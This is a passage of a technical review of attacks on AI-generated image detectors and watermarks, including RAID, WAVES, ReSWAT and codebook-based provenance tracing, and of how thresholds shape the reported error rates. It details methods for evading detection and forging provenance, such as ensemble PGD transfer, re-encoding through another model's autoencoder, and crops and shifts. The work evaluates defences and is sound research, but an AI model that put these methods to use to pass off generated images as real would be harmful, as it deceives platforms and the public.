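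Attribution means also identifying the model that generated an image. A reconstruction-based detector can do this by reconstructing the image with several autoencoders and choosing the one with the smallest error.

### Attacking seven detectors at once

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, published 216,000 attacked pictures on which developers can test their own detectors. They gave the captions of 4,800 photographs to four generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and DeepFloyd IF), for a total of 24,000 pictures including the photographs. They attacked every picture at each of three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255) using PGD, APGD (the self-tuning attack from AutoAttack) and the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which was designed to transfer to other models.

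Each attack worked against seven detectors at the same time:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the average over m = 1, …, 7 of L(f_m(x + δ), y),

where f_m is detector m, y is the correct label and L is the cross-entropy loss. A change that raises this average has to exploit weaknesses that the detectors share. Three of the seven use CLIP: UnivFD, a detector by Koutlis and Papadopoulos, and one version of DRCT, a method that trains on photographs and a diffusion model's reconstructions of them. The others are the detectors by Wang and Corvi, a second version of DRCT built on the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and a detector by Cavia and colleagues that judges patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Four of them needed retraining first, because the published versions did badly on these pictures. Wang's AUC was 0.46 before retraining and 0.99 afterwards.

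The search took only ten steps, which would be a reason for suspicion in a white-box test. It matters less here because a long search tends to exploit quirks of the detectors it was built on, and that doesn't help against a different detector. When Eddoubi and colleagues used 30 steps, their measure of success changed by at most 4.6 points.

This attack success rate is the relative fall in AUC, not the share of pictures that evade detection. A detector that drops from an AUC of 0.99 to 0.50 does no better than chance, yet the attack success rate is only 49%. A rate of 100% means an AUC of zero, where every real picture scores higher than every generated one.

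The AUC can fall that far because Eddoubi and colleagues attacked the real photographs too. Suppose every generated picture scores 2, every photograph scores 0, and an attack can shift any score by 1.5. If the attacker changes only the generated pictures, they score 0.5 and still rank above the photographs, so the AUC stays at 1. If the attacker also raises the photographs to 1.5, the AUC drops to zero. With a threshold of 1, the generated pictures evade detection in both cases, but in the second the detector also flags every photograph. An AUC near zero therefore reflects both evasion and false alarms, and a forger who cares only about evasion would lower the AUC less.

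### Transfer follows the architecture

PGD at 16/255 with a detector's own gradients reduced the AUC of all seven detectors to 0.05 or less, and five fell to zero. The table shows the relative fall in AUC, in per cent, when Eddoubi and colleagues built the attack on other detectors at the same budget.

| Attack built on | CLIP detectors | Wang, Corvi | DRCT, ConvNeXt | Cavia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
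| One CLIP detector | 77.6–95.4 | 3.6–5.5 | 21.6–52.4 | 27.8–31.8 |
| Wang or Corvi | 2.2–41.4 | 93.3–99.3 | 65.9–90.8 | 56.5–59.4 |
| DRCT, ConvNeXt | 3.4–26.9 | 3.6–7.7 | – | 34.5 |
| Cavia | 0.6–18.5 | 4.2–7.6 | 5.9 | – |
| The six others together | 86.5–97.6 | 73.5–87.0 | 78.2 | 54.7 |

An attack built on one CLIP detector also defeated the other two, but barely affected Wang's or Corvi's. An attack built on either Wang's or Corvi's detector defeated the other, because Corvi's network is a modified version of Wang's. At 16/255, every attack built on a single detector left at least one other almost unaffected, lowering its AUC by 7.5% or less. But at 32/255, an attack built on Corvi's detector lowered every other detector's AUC by at least 15%.

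Attacks built on the whole ensemble lowered the AUC of every held-out detector by more than half, so they are an option for an attacker who doesn't know the target's design. Knowing the design may let the attacker do better with a single detector. For example, the attack built on the ensemble of six lowered the AUC of Wang's detector by 73.5%, while the one built on Corvi's detector alone lowered it by 99.3%.

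The results in the last row still slightly favor the attacker, because most of the held-out detectors had a close relative among the six in the ensemble. Leaving out one CLIP detector leaves two others, and leaving out Wang's leaves Corvi's. Cavia's detector had no close relative there, and its performance dropped the least.

A fairer test uses detectors that had no part in building the attack. Eddoubi and colleagues tested nine such detectors on the published PGD images. They built four of these themselves by training a linear layer on top of existing vision networks, on the same data they used to retrain four of the seven detectors. Only the other five, which came with their makers' own weights, had independent training data. The table gives AUCs.

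| Detector | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four linear classifiers | 0.82–0.89 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.59–0.70 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

OmniAID and DDA collapsed, while the others lost between an eighth and just over a quarter of their AUC at 16/255. Saving the images as PNG files changed the AUCs by at most 0.01, so the attacks still work after lossless saving.

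### What does it mean to pass RAID?

A detector that fails on RAID is not robust at that budget, because the pictures it misclassifies are counterexamples. Random noise can't explain the failures, since noise of the same size lowered the AUC by only 9.8% to 15.9% in a control test. But the budgets are large. The average SSIM between attacked and original pictures was 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and Eddoubi and colleagues explicitly don't call these changes imperceptible. A failure at 32/255 is therefore weak evidence that a forger who needs the picture to look clean could fool the detector.

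Withstanding an attack built on another detector is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, Wang's detector kept an AUC of about 0.94 against attacks built on CLIP detectors, but its AUC fell to zero against an attack that used its own gradients. The nine detectors outside the ensemble could be just as fragile, since the white-box tests covered only the seven in it.

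Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. All the main results use the PGD pictures, which are weaker than the CWA ones at small budgets. At 8/255, with the target detector left out of the ensemble, PGD lowered the seven AUCs by 70.6% on average and CWA by 85.7%. For Wang's detector, the drops were 53.8% and 93.7%. A developer who tests only on the PGD pictures could report a detector as fairly robust when the CWA pictures in the same collection would break it.

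Another weakness of a fixed set of pictures, compared with a live attack, is that anyone can train on it. A detector might learn to recognise the particular noise that these three attacks leave, as the frequency filter that Lorenz and colleagues trained did with AutoAttack, and pass the test without resisting any new attack. Eddoubi and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. It takes under an hour to run for each detector.

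### After an upload

Platforms usually shrink and compress pictures before they reach a detector. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tests whether attacks still work after this processing, using four detectors (Corvi's, UnivFD and both versions of DRCT) and 1,500 pictures, half of them real. The generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o and a collection of pictures that people had mistaken for photographs.

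All five attacks had a budget of 8/255 and no access to the target's weights. One ran PGD on a single other detector. The ensemble attack used the other three detectors together, and the diverse input attack also used all three but randomly resized the picture at every step. The universal attack searched for one pattern of noise that works on any picture. The last attack estimated the gradient from up to 500 queries to the target.

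Medium processing shrank the pictures to 75% of their size and saved them as JPEGs at quality 50, which is close to what social media platforms do. Heavy processing blurred them, halved their size, compressed them at quality 20 and added noise. The table gives the TPR at a 5% FPR, in per cent, averaged over the detectors and collections.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
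| None | 59.7 | 48.5 | 34.8 |
| PGD on one other detector | 18.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |
| Ensemble | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Diverse input | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Universal | 0.2 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Queries | 31.9 | 21.9 | 10.9 |

Processing the images damages the adversarial noise, so the TPR under the ensemble attack rises from zero to 8%. It also damages the traces that the detectors rely on, so the TPR without any attack falls from about 60% to 35%. Even after processing, the TPRs under attack are close to the 5% that a detector would reach by flagging images at random. Processing was least effective against the diverse input attack, because that attack's search already included resizing.

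On unattacked pictures, heavy processing lowered UnivFD's score only from 65.9% to 62.4%, but lowered that of the ConvNeXt version of DRCT from 51.6% to 12.8%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that CLIP detectors rely on high-level features that survive compression. Compression also seems to help CLIP detectors more than others against attacks. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests at 16/255, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's effect on the three CLIP detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%, but left it at 55.6% or more on the other four.

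The zeros in the table may slightly overstate the damage. Mavali and colleagues also attacked the real pictures, which raises those pictures' scores. If they set the 5% threshold on the attacked real pictures, as the usual calculation does, it was stricter than one a platform would set on clean photographs. But accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was only 1.1% under the ensemble attack, so at least 97.8% of the generated pictures must have passed as real.

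A more serious problem with the ensemble figures is that the paper's table and text disagree. The table gives an average AUC of 0.001 under this attack and 0.000 for Corvi's detector, while the text gives 0.14 and 0.50. For Corvi's detector, the text looks more plausible. Single attacks built on each of the other three detectors had left it with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.76, and it would be surprising if averaging three attacks that barely transfer produced a perfect one. Eddoubi and colleagues measured 0.26 for Corvi's detector at the same budget, even though their ensemble included its close relative, Wang's detector. Mavali and colleagues have published their code, so someone could rerun the test. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the ensemble defeats detectors that have a relative in it, and that its effect on a detector without one is uncertain.

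### Commercial detectors

Mavali and colleagues also tested the diverse input attack, built on all four detectors, against HIVE's free web service with 200 images. HIVE's TPR at a 5% FPR fell from 99% to 62% at a budget of 4/255 and to 30% at 8/255. HIVE confirmed the results.

At HIVE's recommended threshold of 0.9, the attack reduced accuracy more on real photographs than on its intended targets, generated images, in one of the two collections. When the attack budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, the share of attacked photographs that HIVE recognised as real fell from 82% to 69.4%, while its success on generated images rose from 72% to 82%. The same pattern made the scores of DinoHash's companion detector hard to interpret. Mavali and colleagues suspect that HIVE treats strong noise in high-resolution images as a sign of AI generation. If so, anyone could discredit a real photograph by adding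 noise to it.

Eddoubi and colleagues tested both commercial services on 50 generated pictures, before and after an attack. Sightengine detected 66% before the attack and none after it. HIVE went from 60% to 44%, but that drop is only eight pictures, so it is weak evidence either way. HIVE's starting rate was low compared with the near-perfect scores in the other study, probably because of the small 256-pixel crops or the older generators.

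### A sturdier CLIP

Many detectors use CLIP, so a CLIP that resists attacks could protect all of them. Mavali and colleagues replaced the CLIP in UnivFD with RobustCLIP, an existing version fine-tuned on attacked images, and retrained only the final linear layer. With the RobustCLIP model fine-tuned at 4/255, the TPR on clean images fell from 65.9% to 54.4%, but it rose from 0.0% to 29.7% under the diverse input attack and from 0.0% to 37.9% under the ensemble attack.

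However, these attacks were built on detectors with ordinary backbones. How well an attack transfers depends on the architecture, and RobustCLIP's features differ from ordinary CLIP's, so some of the gain may come from this difference rather than from real resistance. Testing an attack built on another RobustCLIP detector would separate the two effects.

### Reconstruction-based detectors

Reconstruction-based detectors have no trained classifier to attack, but *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) reports that this doesn't make them safer. The autoencoder that reconstructs the images is itself a neural network with gradients, and for open models it is public. Slight changes to a generated picture can make the autoencoder reproduce it badly, so that the detector classifies it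 as a photograph.

The attack was tested against AEROBLADE and two successors, HFI and RDD, on 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs, and it changed only the generated ones. The AUC of all three detectors fell to 0.5 or below with perturbations of about 3/255 or 4/255. The attack never used the detectors. An attack built on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux also worked against detectors running another of the three, so an attacker doesn't need to know which one the detector runs. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors a little, but stronger compression did not.

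Demchenko and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the principle the detectors share. The transfer results support this, with some qualifications. All three detectors measured the error with the same LPIPS distance. An attack that used plain squared error instead was considerably weaker, and it failed against HFI and RDD when they used only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder. RDD also has an optional second score, which measures how well the diffusion model can remove noise from the compressed picture. On the 100 pictures where they tried it, this score became more reliable as the attack grew stronger, because the attack pushes pictures away from anything the model would produce. The attack did not target this score, so an attack on both scores together is needed to show how much protection it adds.

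### Tracing autoregressive images without a watermark

Autoregressive image models build a picture from tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. Each token stands for one vector in a fixed codebook, and a decoder turns the chosen vectors into pixels. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (Zhao, Kerner and colleagues, 2026) uses the codebook as a natural fingerprint, which needs no watermark and works on pictures already in circulation.

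Suppose the codebook entries were the whole numbers. A generated picture started out as whole numbers, so if a checker could run the decoder backwards exactly, it would find values like 3.00 and 7.00. A photograph could land anywhere and would be 0.25 from the nearest whole number on average. The method computes this distance in many dimensions. If f is the list of vectors that the checker recovers from picture x, and q(f) replaces each with its nearest codebook entry, then

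QuantLoss(x) = ‖f − q(f)‖₂,

and a low value points to the model that owns the codebook.

The hard part is running the decoder backwards. The model's own encoder does this poorly, so Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the encoder on 10,000 to 50,000 pictures from the same model, which took about 5 to 42 hours. For the model RAR, this raised the TPR at a 1% FPR from 6.2% to 100% against ImageNet photographs. A second signal comes from comparing the picture with its reconstruction and correcting for how complex the picture is.

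The table gives the TPR at a 1% FPR against ImageNet photographs, in per cent, with 1,000 pictures on each side.

| Model | Plain reconstruction error | LatentTracer | AEDR | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 33.6 | 93.5 | 50.9 | 100.0 |
| RAR | 3.8 | 6.0 | 29.5 | 100.0 |
| Taming | 27.5 | 73.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| VAR | 1.4 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 100.0 |
| Infinity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.4 |

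The last column uses whichever signal worked best for each model, and that choice greatly affects the results. For Infinity, QuantLoss alone gave 99.4%, but combining it with the reconstruction signal gave 0.0%. For VAR, QuantLoss alone gave 0.4% until the researchers added a slower search for the original tokens. A single rule fixed in advance for a new model might do much worse than the results in the table.

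The margin is also small for Infinity, whose images lie on average 0.0109 from the codebook, compared with 0.0116 for photographs. A rise of about 6% would bring a generated image to the average photograph's distance. For RAR, the distance would have to grow about 2.6 times. The amount of pixel noise needed for either change depends on how sensitive the fine-tuned encoder is, which the distances alone don't measure.

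Zhao and colleagues designed the method mainly for honest owners who want to find their own pictures, for instance to keep them out of training data. They treat a malicious owner, who knows the method and adds noise to increase an image's distance to the nearest codebook entry, as a harder case. This owner has the codebook, the decoder and everything needed to train the same encoder. The distance has a usable gradient almost everywhere, so the attack doesn't need the workarounds that rounding usually requires. The method's good results after blur and JPEG compression are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand this attacker. Robustness to social media processing likewise did not protect the tamper localiser IF-OSN.

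### Naming the right model

Distinguishing generated images from photographs is easier than distinguishing one generator's images from another's. Zhao and colleagues retrained the general detector AIDE on 50,000 images and tested whether it could distinguish RAR's images from those of other autoregressive models. Its TPR at a 1% FPR ranged from 25.9% to 73.2%, depending on the other model, while their own method reached at least 99.9%.

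Their method traces a picture to an autoencoder, though, not to the complete generator, so it can't tell apart pictures from different generators built on the same autoencoder. Zhao and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that such generators learn from the same tokens and produce similar pictures.

The method also traces a picture only to the last autoencoder that processed it. When Zhao and colleagues passed RAR's pictures through the encoder and decoder of another model, Taming, the method attributed them to Taming instead of RAR, because the second codebook overwrites the traces of the first. Someone could therefore remove one model's trace and forge another's in a single step, without computing a gradient.

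## How do the reported rates depend on the transformations and the threshold?

Passing a generated picture through a second model's autoencoder changed which model it seemed to come from, and required no gradients. Cropping, rotating or blurring a picture can also defeat a detector, and anyone can do it. Whether a published true positive rate reflects these weaknesses depends on which edits the testers tried, how strongly they applied them and which threshold they used.

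### Transform families

A transform family is the set of edits that a test allows. The tester has to specify the types of edit (such as rotation and JPEG compression), the range of strengths (such as up to 10 degrees, quality 50 or higher) and whether each picture gets one edit or several in a row. DinoHash's simulated screenshot, for example, was a chain of a heavy crop, strong compression and added clutter.

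Hayes, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media*, give a formal version for watermarks. If W adds the mark to a picture s and D is the detector, the scheme is resilient to a family when

D(T(W(s))) = 1 and D(T(s)) = 0 for every edit T in the family, with high probability.

So the detector has to find the mark in edited images that carry one without reporting a mark in edited images that don't. Many papers test only whether it finds marks that are there.

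Most detectors are trained and tested on the same family of edits. A network is unlikely to tolerate an edit it wasn't trained on, so developers add the edits they expect to the training images, then test on those edits to check whether the training worked. Software also limits which edits they use. Hayes and colleagues trained only on edits they could compute gradients through, since approximating the gradients of the others would have made training far too slow. A test on the training family measures how well the detector learned to handle those edits, and gives little indication of how it handles edits the developers did not anticipate.

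### Why a norm budget misses a crop

Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white vertical stripes one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is 255/255, the largest possible, yet people would see the same stripes. Photographs are smoother, but along the edge of a dark roof against a bright sky, a one-pixel shift can still change a pixel's value by 100 or more out of 255. A test with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore contains almost no shifted, cropped or rotated photographs, so a detector can pass it perfectly and still fail on all of them.

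The simple block watermark from the section on tamper localisers can become undetectable after a shift of one pixel. Its detector multiplies each pixel by a sign from a fixed list and averages the products over 64 pixels, which gives 4 for an intact block. After the shift, the detector multiplies each pixel by the sign meant for its neighbour. If the signs are random, the products mostly cancel and the average drops to about 0, as it would on an unmarked picture.

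Real watermarks fail this way as well. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) shifted 512×512-pixel images by eight pixels. At a threshold meant to flag 20% of unmarked images, the shift reduced the TPR of the Gaussian Shading watermark from 100% to 23.5%, which is close to chance. The generator stores each 8×8-pixel block as one position in its compressed image, so the shift probably moved the whole hidden pattern by one position. Tree-Ring, which hides its pattern in the frequencies of the starting noise, had a TPR of 100% after an eight-pixel shift but 21.0% after a 32-pixel shift.

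Rotation is a geometric edit with a single parameter, and there are only 181 whole-degree angles from −90 to 90. A tester, or an attacker with access to the detector, can find the worst angle by trying them all, which takes no gradients and little computing time.

### ReSWAT and chains of edits

Hayes and colleagues built ReSWAT, one of the early watermarks trained against a transform family. The detector is a network f with weights θ. To mark a picture, the program uses PGD to search for a small change δ that makes the detector as sure as possible that the mark is present. The mark is thus an adversarial example that works in the owner's favour. The training objective is

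minimise over θ the average over s of max over T of [ ℓ(f(T(s + δ)), 1) + ℓ(f(T(s)), 0) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the detector's error and 1 and 0 stand for marked and unmarked. Both kinds of picture go through the edits. The program can't check a whole family at every step, so it draws a few random edits and trains on the worst.

For ImageNet photographs, the family of transformations contained Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 (about 64 pixel-value steps), rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, crops of up to 10 pixels in each direction, mirroring and slight brightening. The researchers trained some detectors on one random edit at a time and others on all the edits in sequence. Every detector was right on all 20,000 unedited test pictures, half of them marked, but on edited pictures the detectors trained on sequences resisted every attack better. Sequences of edits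 also resemble what happens to a picture online, where somebody crops it, an app resizes it and a platform compresses it.

The researchers then measured how strong a mark ReSWAT and Broken Arrows, the keyed watermark from 2008, each needed for the detector to be right on more than 99% of edited copies. Under noise, both needed about equally visible marks. Under cropping and rotation, ReSWAT needed only a faint mark, while Broken Arrows needed one that badly distorted the picture. Broken Arrows mostly won Gesny and Giboulot's 2026 comparison, but that comparison left out cropping and rotation, so the two results are compatible.

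ReSWAT's results are weaker evidence of robustness to other edits, because it was tested on the same family of edits it was trained on. Those edits varied in strength. The noise was heavy, but a 10-pixel crop removes under 5% of the width of a 224-pixel image. The attacker in the removal test chose edits at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones. Anyone with the detector's weights can produce the mark, because it is computed from the detector's gradient. Hayes and colleagues treat the detector as a substitute for a secret key, and they also trained a version meant to reject marks made with other detectors.

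### WAVES

By 2023 each watermark paper had its own list of edits, quality measure and error rate. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test that applies 26 attacks to 5,000 pictures from each of three collections, and reports the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% alongside the damage to the picture. Earlier evaluations had used between 2 and 12 attacks, and usually reported bit accuracy or the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

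The attacks come in three groups. Distortions are ordinary edits such as rotation, blur and compression, alone or combined. Regeneration attacks redraw the image with a generative model, up to four times. Adversarial attacks run PGD against a substitute network, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The substitute is either a public image encoder or a detector that the attacker trained on marked images.

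The damage score combines eight quality measures, with 0.1 and 0.9 as the cutoffs for the least and most damaged tenths of all the attacked pictures. The table gives TPRs in per cent at an FPR of 0.1%, averaged over the strengths of each attack. StegaStamp is a learned watermark designed to survive in the physical world.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Damage (Tree-Ring pictures) |
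|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 37.5 | 59.4 | 35.7 | 0.65 |
| Crop and resize | 33.2 | 99.5 | 54.0 | 0.46 |
| Blur | 56.3 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 1.22 |
| JPEG compression | 92.9 | 79.3 | 99.8 | 0.28 |
| All distortions combined | 40.3 | 33.4 | 79.5 | 0.91 |
| Redrawn once by a diffusion model | 61.2 | 0.1 | 94.3 | 0.32 |
| Redrawn four times | 44.3 | 0.0 | 90.9 | 0.47 |
| PGD on the generator's public autoencoder | 44.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.25 |
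| PGD on a detector trained on marked and unmarked pictures | 49.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.15 |

Each watermark has a different weakness. Tree-Ring's detector recovers the starting noise through the generator's autoencoder, so an attack that disturbs the autoencoder's output also disturbs the watermark, with little damage to the picture. Stable Signature adds its mark in the decoder, the last stage of the generator, so reconstructing the picture with another decoder removes the mark. Its detection rate of zero under blur is less worrying, because blur damaged the pictures more than anything else in the table.

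The researchers conclude that all three watermarks are relatively robust to distortions. That is generous, since rotation alone brought StegaStamp down to 35.7%. They report that training Stable Signature's extractor, the network that reads the mark, with blur and rotation made it more robust to both but slightly reduced picture quality. Much of the table therefore reflects which edits each developer included in training.

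Like a norm budget, the damage score in WAVES can differ from a person's judgment of an edit. Under this score, rotating a picture counts as twice as damaging as redrawing it, probably partly because two of the eight measures, PSNR and SSIM, compare pixels in the same position and so give a tilted picture a poor score. A person would often prefer the tilted picture, because its content is authentic. The WAVES ranking of attacks therefore understates the threat from geometric edits.

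StegaStamp's 100% detection rate under the adversarial attacks is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because none of the attackers had its decoder. The researchers suggest that the substitute detectors relied on different features from the real one. In Gesny and Giboulot's white-box tests, attackers removed other learned watermarks with changes smaller than a rounding error.

Later work has mostly added to this test. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, still describes WAVES as the first comprehensive benchmark. It also lists MarkDiffusion, an open-source toolkit that measures detectability, picture quality and robustness for watermarks in diffusion models. A shared toolkit makes results easier to repeat. Newer studies also test edits that WAVES didn't include. Yossef and colleagues instructed an image-editing model to change the pictures,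 and ran every edit on unmarked pictures too, which measures the FPR again after editing.

### One watermark at three thresholds

Yossef and colleagues propose a watermark that doesn't alter any pixels. The system generates several candidate pictures for each request, and a network converts each one into a short code of bits that depends on its content, so an edit that preserves the content should not change the code. A secret key gives every code a score between 0 and 1, and the system tends to return a candidate with a high score. The detector recomputes a picture's code and flags the picture if the code's score reaches a threshold τ.

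This design limits the TPR because the returned picture is always one of N ordinary candidates. If 1% of ordinary pictures trigger the detector, the chance that at least one of 32 candidates does is at most 32%, so no selection rule can achieve a higher TPR. In general, TPR ≤ N × FPR. With 32 candidates and unedited pictures, the measured TPR was 13.5% at an FPR of 1%, 47.8% at 5% and 92.0% at 20%. The researchers present their main single-picture results at an FPR of 20%, which would be useless to a platform with a million honest uploads because about 200,000 of them would be flagged. They recommend their method for judging several pictures from one source together. For ten unedited pictures from the same account, the TPR was 99.7% at an FPR of 1%.

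The table compares the 32-candidate version to three watermarks that control the generator's starting noise, all of which had a TPR of 100% on unedited pictures. The figures are TPRs in per cent for single pictures. The geometric edits are four crops and two shifts. The editing model changed the colour or material of an object, removed clutter, inserted a cat or moved the camera.

| Watermark | Geometric, FPR 1% | Geometric, 5% | Geometric, 20% | Editing model, 1% | Editing model, 5% | Editing model, 20% |
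|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yossef and colleagues | 5.9 | 21.7 | 48.2 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 66.2 |
| Tree-Ring | 19.5 | 26.6 | 46.7 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Gaussian Shading | 1.8 | 11.5 | 27.4 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| SEAL | 1.2 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Which watermark does better depends on the threshold. After geometric edits, the new method does slightly better than Tree-Ring at the 20% threshold, worse at 5% and much worse at 1%. After changes by the editing model, it does better at 20% and 5% but worse at 1%. The editing-model comparison uses only 80 pictures, so the gap at 1% is about eight pictures.

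The FPR after editing also affects how to interpret the 20% columns. On unmarked pictures with geometric edits, Gaussian Shading's detector had an FPR of 23.7%, so its TPR of 27.4% is less than four points above chance. SEAL flagged 14.5% of marked pictures and 19.2% of unmarked ones, so at that threshold a SEAL flag on a cropped picture is no evidence that the mark is present.

Some FPRs can't be reached with any threshold. The version with eight candidates uses 4-bit codes, so there are only 16. If ordinary pictures are spread evenly across them, each code covers about 6% of the pictures, and a threshold that accepts even one code exceeds an FPR of 1%. In the editing tests, this version's TPR at 1% FPR was zero, even on unedited pictures. Another of the paper's tables gives a TPR of 4.9% for the same version and FPR, but that value was probably interpolated between two achievable points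 on an averaged curve, where an operator can't set a threshold.

### Calculated and measured false positive rates

Yossef and colleagues prove that the false positive rate of their basic detector is 1 − τ. The key gives each code a random score between 0 and 1, so an unmarked picture has a 20% chance of reaching τ = 0.8. The proof is sound, but a deployed detector's rate can differ from 1 − τ.

The formula averages over all possible keys, but a company uses only one. With 16 equally common codes, about three codes score above 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 across keys. One key could easily accept two codes, an FPR of 12.5%, and another could accept five, an FPR of 31%. The study averages its results over 25 combinations of keys and code assignments, which hides this spread. A company deploying such a detector would need to measure the FPR of its own key.

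An edit can push a picture just over the border between two codes, so the researchers use a detector that also looks up neighbouring codes when a picture is near a border. Each extra code gives the picture another chance to reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, half of all pictures are near a border, and the detector checks one neighbour for each of those. The pictures near a border then reach the threshold with a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 36%, so the overall FPR is 28%, while the formula gives 20%. The researchers therefore set the threshold by measurement.

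The same effect appears in any detector that tries to undo an edit by searching. A watermark decoder might test 100 possible alignments of a cropped picture and keep the best match. If each test had an FPR of 0.1% and the tests were independent, the whole search would have an FPR of 9.5%. Reporting the TPR with the search but the FPR without it makes the detector look far better than it is.

### Why an edit can raise false alarms

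Operators usually choose a threshold using unedited pictures, but edits change the scores of unmarked pictures too. Compression might remove detail that the detector uses to recognize an ordinary photograph, or the detector might treat noise as a sign of AI, as Mavali and colleagues suspected HIVE did.

Compression can raise the false positive rate, and the proportional increase is largest at strict thresholds. Suppose the scores of unmarked pictures follow a bell curve, and compression makes that curve 20% wider. The table shows how the false positive rate changes if the operator keeps a threshold set before compression.

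| FPR on unedited pictures | FPR after compression |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24.2% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

The increase looks harmless at a target FPR of 20%, but at 0.1% it means five times as many false alarms. Yossef and colleagues measured FPRs between 17.2% and 23.7% after editing, against a target of 20%. Most of these tests used 200 pictures, so chance moves a rate of 20% by about three percentage points. The study therefore doesn't show that the edits raised the FPR, and it can't rule out a large increase at 0.1%.

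Calibrating the threshold on edited pictures keeps false alarms acceptably rare even under the worst edit, but the higher threshold this requires lowers the TPR. A paper should report whether it calibrated on edited or unedited pictures.

### How many clean pictures does 0.1% need?

If a detector's true FPR is p, the chance that it raises no false alarm on n independent unmarked pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so a tester who sees no false alarms in about 3,000 pictures can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%. If there is one false alarm, the tester needs about 4,700 pictures. Showing an FPR below one in a million, the standard that Gesny and Giboulot chose, takes about three million pictures with no false alarms.

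Estimating an FPR takes many more pictures than bounding it. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 unmarked pictures. If WAVES used as many unmarked pictures as marked ones, each 0.1% threshold depended on about five pictures out of 5,000, and the true FPR could be from about 0.03% to 0.2%. That is precise enough for comparing watermarks, but not for predicting how many false alarms a platform will get. ReSWAT's detectors made no mistakes on 10,000 unmarked pictures, which puts their FPR below about 0.03%, but only for unedited ImageNet photographs.

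The pictures also have to be independent of each other and of the kind the tester wants an FPR for. A hundred frames from one video count for little more than one picture, and an FPR measured on photographs doesn't measure the rate on drawings or screenshots of text. The tester has to repeat the test for each edit of interest but can reuse the same pictures.

### The average and the worst case

As with the four attacks in AutoAttack, a detector's joint score over several edits can be far below its score on any one of them. A tester can therefore report three figures, which measure different things:

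- The average over edits estimates the TPR on honest uploads, provided the tester weights each edit by how often it happens.
- The TPR under the worst single edit fits an attacker who knows the detector's general weakness but can't check each result.
- The share of pictures that survive every edit fits an attacker who can check.

Published averages usually weight each edit equally, but none of these attackers and few real platforms apply edits in equal proportion. Yossef and colleagues tested 14 kinds of compression and appearance change and six geometric edits. At an FPR of 20%, Tree-Ring's average TPR over all twenty was 84%, but under a crop that keeps the central half of the picture it was 18.5%, below the false positive rate. The average over the geometric edits alone was 46.7%, which combines the 18.5% for the crop with 100% for a shift of eight pixels.

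In WAVES, too, the average TPR is much higher than the TPR under the worst attack. Averaged over its 26 attacks, TPR is 73% for Tree-Ring, 67% for Stable Signature and 89% for StegaStamp, but under the worst attack for each, it is 28%, 0% and 36%. The averages also depend on which attacks are included. Stable Signature averages nearly 100% over the eight adversarial attacks and 12% over the six that regenerate the image, so a benchmark with more attacks of one kind would give it a very different average.

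Yossef and colleagues report results for each edit separately and identify which edits the detector saw in training, so a reader can check how much the choice of edits matters. Among the 14 appearance edits, their method's TPR was lowest, at 58.9%, under salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots) on 3% of the pixels, which neither stage of the network's training had included. A light median filter, also absent from training, had little effect, with a TPR of 87.9%. Crops reduced detection the most, even though the network's original training had included them. Training on an edit therefore does not reliably make a detector robust to it, and only testing can show whether it has.

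### What EU law asks of robustness

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The article does not specify any transformations or error rates.

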